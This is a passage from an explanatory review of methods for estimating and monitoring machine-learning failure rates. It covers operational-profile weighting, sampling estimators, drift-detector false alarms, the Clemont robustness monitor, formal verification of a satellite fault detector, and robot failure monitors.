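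| Points, sparse data | 0.080 | 0.0080 | 0.0083 |
| Points, dense data | 0.0079 | 0.0047 | 0.0052 |
| MNIST | 0.024 | 0.107 | 0.037 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.085 | 0.238 | 0.234 |

Weighting has the largest effect on MNIST, where it cuts the estimate by two thirds. In the main example it raises the estimate, because the boundary between the classes runs through the part of the square where observations are densest.

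The estimate is below the test error for the points and above it for the images. Zhao and colleagues attribute this to the networks for the points being robust and the image networks not being robust. The networks for the points misclassify few inputs inside a cell, while the image networks often misclassify noisy versions of images they classify correctly. The ordinary test does not include these noisy versions.

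That explains the images but not fully the points. If the test set is a fair sample of use, its error rate estimates the same probability as the cell method, so the two should roughly agree. The low estimates more likely come from how the method labels cells that contain no data. It treats the class the model predicts most often in such a cell as the true one. Even a robust network can be wrong throughout a cell, and if that cell has no data, the method records an error rate of zero. The results fit this explanation, since the test error is nearly ten times the estimate when data are sparse but only 1.5 times when they are dense.

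The CIFAR-10 estimate of 23.4% has a different weakness, which is that it describes failures on noisy versions of reconstructed images. Zhao and colleagues compressed each image to 16 numbers with a variational autoencoder, a network that learns to compress and reconstruct images. They divided this compressed space into cells, then tested the classifier in small neighbourhoods of pixels around images from each cell. The test error of 8.5% may better predict the failure rate for a camera that takes clear pictures.

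### An upper bound that does not fit

The paper also gives an upper bound for each artificial dataset, at 97.5% confidence. The formula is the estimate plus 1.96 times the square root of its variance. For the main example, the printed variance is 0.000004, which gives

$$0.004891+1.96\sqrt{0.000004}\approx0.0088,$$

but the printed bound is 0.004899. The numbers fit if the column headed as variance actually holds standard deviations, since $0.004891+1.96\times0.000004=0.004899$. The other two artificial datasets show the same pattern.

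Both versions of the bound are far below the test error of 0.018. The bound accounts for random error in the estimated rates and weights, but not for the possibility that the method mislabeled many cells.

### Where the assumptions fail

The method assumes that all inputs in a cell have the same true class. To choose the cell size, Zhao and colleagues found the smallest distance between two points of different classes, 0.004013, and made the cells 0.004 wide. More data can reveal closer pairs, so the cells may have to shrink. If a cell still contains points of different classes, the method counts every input in it as an error.

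Assuming that each small cell has a single true class is reasonable for photographs, because a small change in the pixels does not turn a cat into a dog. The assumption is a poor fit for lending, because two applicants with identical data can have different outcomes, so even a very small cell may contain more than one true class.

The variance calculation also assumes that the errors in the estimated rates and weights are all independent. But the bumps in the density estimate have a standard deviation of 0.2, or 50 cell widths, so neighbouring cells have nearly the same error in their weights. The total error from 100 neighbouring cells is typically $10s$ if each contributes an independent error of size $s$, but $100s$ if they all share the same error. Zhao and colleagues acknowledge that independence is hard to justify and present the result as a first approximation.

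The number of cells is the main obstacle for images. Dividing each of the 3,072 values of a CIFAR-10 image into two ranges would give $2^{3072}$ cells. Even in the compressed space, Zhao and colleagues tested only the 23,000 cells with the highest estimated use. At 6.74 seconds per cell, testing them takes about 43 hours.

They suggest testing enough cells to cover, say, 99% of use and counting every input in the rest as an error. This is safe but crude. If the tested cells have an error rate of 0.2%, the estimated overall rate is $0.99\times0.002+0.01\approx1.2\%$, most of which comes from the untested cells.

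A follow-up paper, *Reliability Assessment and Safety Arguments for Machine Learning Components in System Assurance* (Dong, Huang and colleagues, 2021), tests a random selection of neighbourhoods around past inputs and weights each result by the estimated density of use there. This reduces the computation but appears to count frequency of use twice, because a random selection of past inputs already contains more of the common ones before any weighting.

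Suppose 90% of inputs are of a common kind with an error rate of 1%, and 10% are of a rare kind with an error rate of 20%. The true failure rate is 2.9%. If the common kind is also nine times as dense as the rare kind, weighting the selection by density raises the common kind's share from 90% to 98.8%, and the estimate falls to 1.2%. A plain average over the selected neighbourhoods would have given the correct 2.9%.

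### Labelling a small sample

A simpler way to estimate a failure rate is to collect inputs from actual use, have people label some of them, and count the errors. This doesn't require cells or guessed labels. Volatility scores can still help the analyst decide which inputs to label, provided the estimate is corrected for how those inputs were selected.

*Test Case Selection for Deep Neural Networks* (2026) compares such strategies for language models that work with code, judging them by how many failures they find and how accurately they estimate the failure rate. One correction it uses is the Hansen–Hurwitz estimator. If $N$ is the number of inputs, $n$ the number of draws, $p_i$ the probability of choosing input $i$ at each draw and $y_i$ is 1 for a failure and 0 otherwise, the estimate is

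$$\hat\theta=\frac{1}{nN}\sum_{i\in\text{sample}}\frac{y_i}{p_i}.$$

Suppose 1,000 of 10,000 inputs have high volatility. An analyst labels 100 of these and 100 of the others, and finds 20 errors in the first group and two in the second. The raw error rate is 11%, but weighting each group by its share of all inputs gives a corrected rate of $0.1\times0.20+0.9\times0.02=3.8\%$. The standard error is about 1.3 percentage points, roughly the same as for 200 inputs chosen at random. However, the analyst has 22 errors to study, whereas a random sample would typically contain about eight.

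The main obstacle to measuring a model's failure rate in use is getting labels. A lender has to wait months for them, and *Label-Free Performance Estimation of Deep Learning Based Radar Detectors in Time-Varying Environments* (2026) states that labels for a radar detector are generally unobservable once the detector is in use.

### Tasks that depend on each other

*A Hierarchical Imprecise Probability Approach to Reliability Assessment of Large Language Models* (Aghazadeh-Chakherlou, Guo and colleagues, 2025) applies operational weighting to language models. It weights the results for each kind of task, such as Python coding or legal reasoning, by how much a user relies on it. It measures reliability as the probability of completing a given number of future tasks without a failure. If the failure rate is known to be 1% and tasks are independent, the probability of completing 100 in a row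 is $0.99^{100}$, or about 37%.

They also use a range of prior beliefs about the failure rate instead of a single one. Suppose a model fails two of 20 tasks, and prior beliefs count as much as ten more tasks. A prior rate of 1% gives an estimate of $(2+0.1)/30=7\%$, and a prior rate of 20% gives $(2+2)/30=13\%$. Reporting the whole range shows how much the estimate still depends on the prior.

The experiments use benchmark datasets, and the calculation assumes that every task starts in a new chat with no memory of earlier ones. In a long conversation, an early mistake can cause later ones, so the answers contain less information about the failure rate than the same number of independent tasks. For example, 100 conversations of 20 answers each, with a correlation of 0.5 between answers in the same conversation, are worth about $2000/(1+19\times0.5)=190$ independent answers.

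### When use changes

A weighted estimate becomes outdated when the operational profile changes. Banks can look for such changes with PSI, the index used earlier to compare volatile customers with the rest, but frequent checks produce false alarms. *When Drift Detectors cry Wolf* (2026) simulated 30 days of monitoring and found that PSI gave frequent false alarms when a batch had fewer than about 200 observations.

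Under the chance distribution of PSI given earlier, a batch of 100 customers sets off a false alarm 35% of the time with ten bins, a very large reference group and a limit of 0.1. The rate falls to 1.8% for a batch of 200, but a bank that checks 20 variables every day for 30 days makes 600 comparisons and can still expect about 11 false alarms. In the simulation, a stricter limit that allowed for the number of comparisons greatly reduced false alarms but often missed real changes.

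### An alarm for inconsistent decisions

Instead of estimating how often a model will be unstable, a bank can watch for instability in its actual decisions. Gupta, Henzinger and colleagues (2025), in *Monitoring Robustness and Individual Fairness*, built a tool called Clemont that does this without access to the model's internals. It stores every past input $x_i$ with its output $z_i$. When a new input $x$ gets output $z$, it raises an alarm if

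$$d_X(x,x_i)\le\varepsilon\quad\text{and}\quad d_Z(z,z_i)>\delta$$

for any past $i$, where $d_X$ and $d_Z$ are distances between inputs and between outputs. It also lists all the past cases that conflict with the new one, so that a person can examine them.

The monitor needs no true labels and no invented perturbations. It also reflects the operational profile, because it compares only inputs that people have submitted. However, it can find instability only after two similar inputs have arrived, whereas volatility scores are available for the first customer. If one pair of customers in a million is close enough to compare, 100 customers will almost never include such a pair, while 10,000 customers will include about 50 such pairs. Until similar pairs arrive, a lack of alarms is weak evidence of stability.

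An alarm also doesn't show whether either decision was wrong, or which one. If a lender's threshold is 0.20 and two similar applicants have predicted risks of 0.199 and 0.201, comparing their decisions sets off an alarm, but comparing their predicted risks using a tolerance of 0.05 does not.

### Searching the past quickly

The difficult part is finding the stored inputs close to a new input before the next one arrives. The simplest method compares the new input with every stored one, so it slows down as the history grows. Gupta and colleagues offer two faster designs for long histories.

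One monitor keeps older inputs in an index, such as a tree that repeatedly splits the input space in two, so that a search can skip most of them. Because rebuilding the index for every new input would be slow, the monitor puts recent inputs in a short list and searches both. When the list reaches a set length, the monitor moves those inputs into the index.

The other design divides each variable into intervals of width $\varepsilon$ and records which combinations of intervals have occurred in a binary decision diagram, a compact data structure. If $\varepsilon$ is one year of age, customers aged 34.0 and 34.9 share an interval, so they are close enough on age. Customers aged 34.0 and 35.9 are in adjacent intervals but 1.9 years apart, so the monitor has to check the exact values. It needs no exact comparison for inputs whose intervals are further apart.

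When $d_X$ is the largest difference in any variable, several processors can split the search by variable. Each one finds the past inputs that are close on its variables, and the monitor keeps those that every processor found.

Gupta and colleagues tested the monitors on standard datasets. The simple method, which compares each input with all the others, took 0.69 milliseconds per person on Adult, a census dataset of 48,800 people, and 3.71 milliseconds per image on 20,000 CIFAR-10 images. On 10,000 ImageNet images with 150,500 input values each, it took 0.26 seconds per image and 64 GB of memory. It was usually the fastest method on these short histories, but a tree search on 16 threads was faster on CIFAR-10, at 1.87 milliseconds.

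One ordinary model trained on the Adult dataset triggered alarms for 23.2% of people, compared with 2.5% for a version trained to treat similar people alike. On COMPAS, a dataset about reoffending, the same kind of training reduced alarms only from 55.4% to 40.6%. On deliberately altered CIFAR-10 images, the violation rate was 0.948 for an ordinary network and 0.196 for a robust one. These two rates appear under a percentage heading but are almost certainly fractions, since attacks usually fool an ordinary network most of the time.

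Another experiment shows that fewer alarms can mean worse data. Gupta and colleagues used a separate network to measure how similar images were in content, and corrupted some of the images. In most cases, stronger corruption led to fewer alarms. They suspect that the corrupted images no longer counted as close to the originals, so the monitor stopped comparing them. A bank's monitor could also raise fewer alarms if a data fault made new applicants look very different from all earlier ones.

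The search is exact, so the monitor finds every conflict that meets its definition. But all the tests replayed existing datasets, some with deliberately altered images or artificial decisions. Gupta and colleagues do not report a trial with a model in live use, so the alarm rates don't show how many alarms a bank or hospital would get, or how many would be worth investigating.

### Verifying a satellite's fault detector

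A different approach is to establish before deployment which disturbances a model can tolerate. *Formal Verification of Local Robustness of a Classification Algorithm* (Longuet, Elouazzani and colleagues, 2025) does this for software that detects early signs of failure in reaction wheels, the spinning discs that turn a satellite. The software reads a time series of the wheel's speed and friction and looks for four kinds of anomaly, called A to D to keep the details confidential, each with three levels of urgency.

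Ordinary code first summarises the friction changes as histograms, and two small neural networks use these to detect anomalies C and D. A verifier called Marabou can give a definite answer for networks this small, with one hidden layer of ten neurons. It cannot analyse the code that produces the histograms, so Longuet and colleagues used an approximation:

1. Apply one kind of disturbance to a time series ten times and compute the ten histograms.
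2. Record the lowest and highest value in each bar of the histogram.
3. Ask Marabou whether any histogram between these limits would get a different class.

The proof covers only the histograms between the limits, not every disturbed time series. If the disturbances are random, an eleventh copy could fall outside the range of the first ten in any given bar up to $2/11$, or 18%, of the time. Longuet and colleagues found that using 100 copies widened the limits by only about 2%, so such misses are probably small. The limits can also include histograms that no real disturbance would produce, so a counterexample may be a false alarm.

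They applied the test to correctly classified series and reported the share with a proof for each class, type of disturbance and strength:

| Disturbance | Main finding |
|---|---|
| Uniform noise | Much better tolerated than the other two kinds of noise |
| Gaussian noise | At high strength, the networks may miss anomalies |
| Poisson noise | The hardest; at high strength, proofs of detection can fail for all anomalous series |
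| Slow sensor drift | Little effect on the class |
| Missing readings, up to 50% | Little effect for most classes |
| Rescaling of the whole signal | Changes above 2% strongly affect the class |

Rescaling often changed the urgency level, but the networks were quite robust when only detecting whether an anomaly was present. The remaining errors were more often missed anomalies than false alarms. These differences are a reason for an engineer to check the sensors' calibration before worrying about lost readings.

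Longuet and colleagues also looked for regions where the class is guaranteed. For example, they proved that any histogram within the limits for the lowest urgency of anomaly C, and with a weighted sum between 1.32 and 1.83, gets that class. These conditions excluded 11% of the histograms in that class. They found similar conditions for the highest urgency and for the absence of anomaly C, but none for the middle level or for anomaly D. A satellite could use such conditions as a simple monitor, because checking them for each new histogram takes little computation.

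The study used stored, labelled data and reports no test in orbit.

### Evidence from robots

Dong and colleagues came closer to field conditions by applying their failure-rate method to a simulated underwater vehicle and a real wheeled robot that recognises five kinds of traffic sign. For the wheeled robot, adversarial training lowered the detector's average precision from 0.98 to about 0.81, and the failure-rate estimates suggested that this loss could outweigh the gain in robustness. The estimates also stabilised as the number of sampled neighbourhoods grew. This shows that the sample was large enough, but checking whether the estimated failure rate was right requires counting the robot's errors on new signs.

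More recent studies monitor robots for failed tasks rather than inconsistent responses to similar inputs, but they show how alarms can go wrong outside the conditions used to set them. In *RESCUE* (2026), a monitor set to give false alarms in 5% of validation runs gave them in 26.5% of test runs. All the monitors tested also tended to raise the alarm too late. When the robot carried on after an alarm, more than half of the assessable alarms came after the last point at which stopping would have helped.

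*Streaming Failure Forecasting* (2026) describes a monitor that keeps adjusting its threshold after deployment. In simulation, it gave false alarms in 8–9% of successful runs, close to its 10% target, but the rate rose to 19–37% when several conditions changed at once. For a real robot, the researchers had only five runs to set the threshold with. That is too few for a 10% target, because the next successful run would exceed even a threshold above all five scores up to one time in six, or 17%. The paper therefore reports no false-alarm rate for the real robot.

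Zhao describes validating a complete method for language models, from the user's profile to the final failure rate, as an open research task. A basic field test does not need to be large. In the two-dimensional example, the cell method predicts about five errors in 1,000 new inputs and the test error predicts 18, so labelling those 1,000 inputs would usually be enough to tell which forecast was closer.
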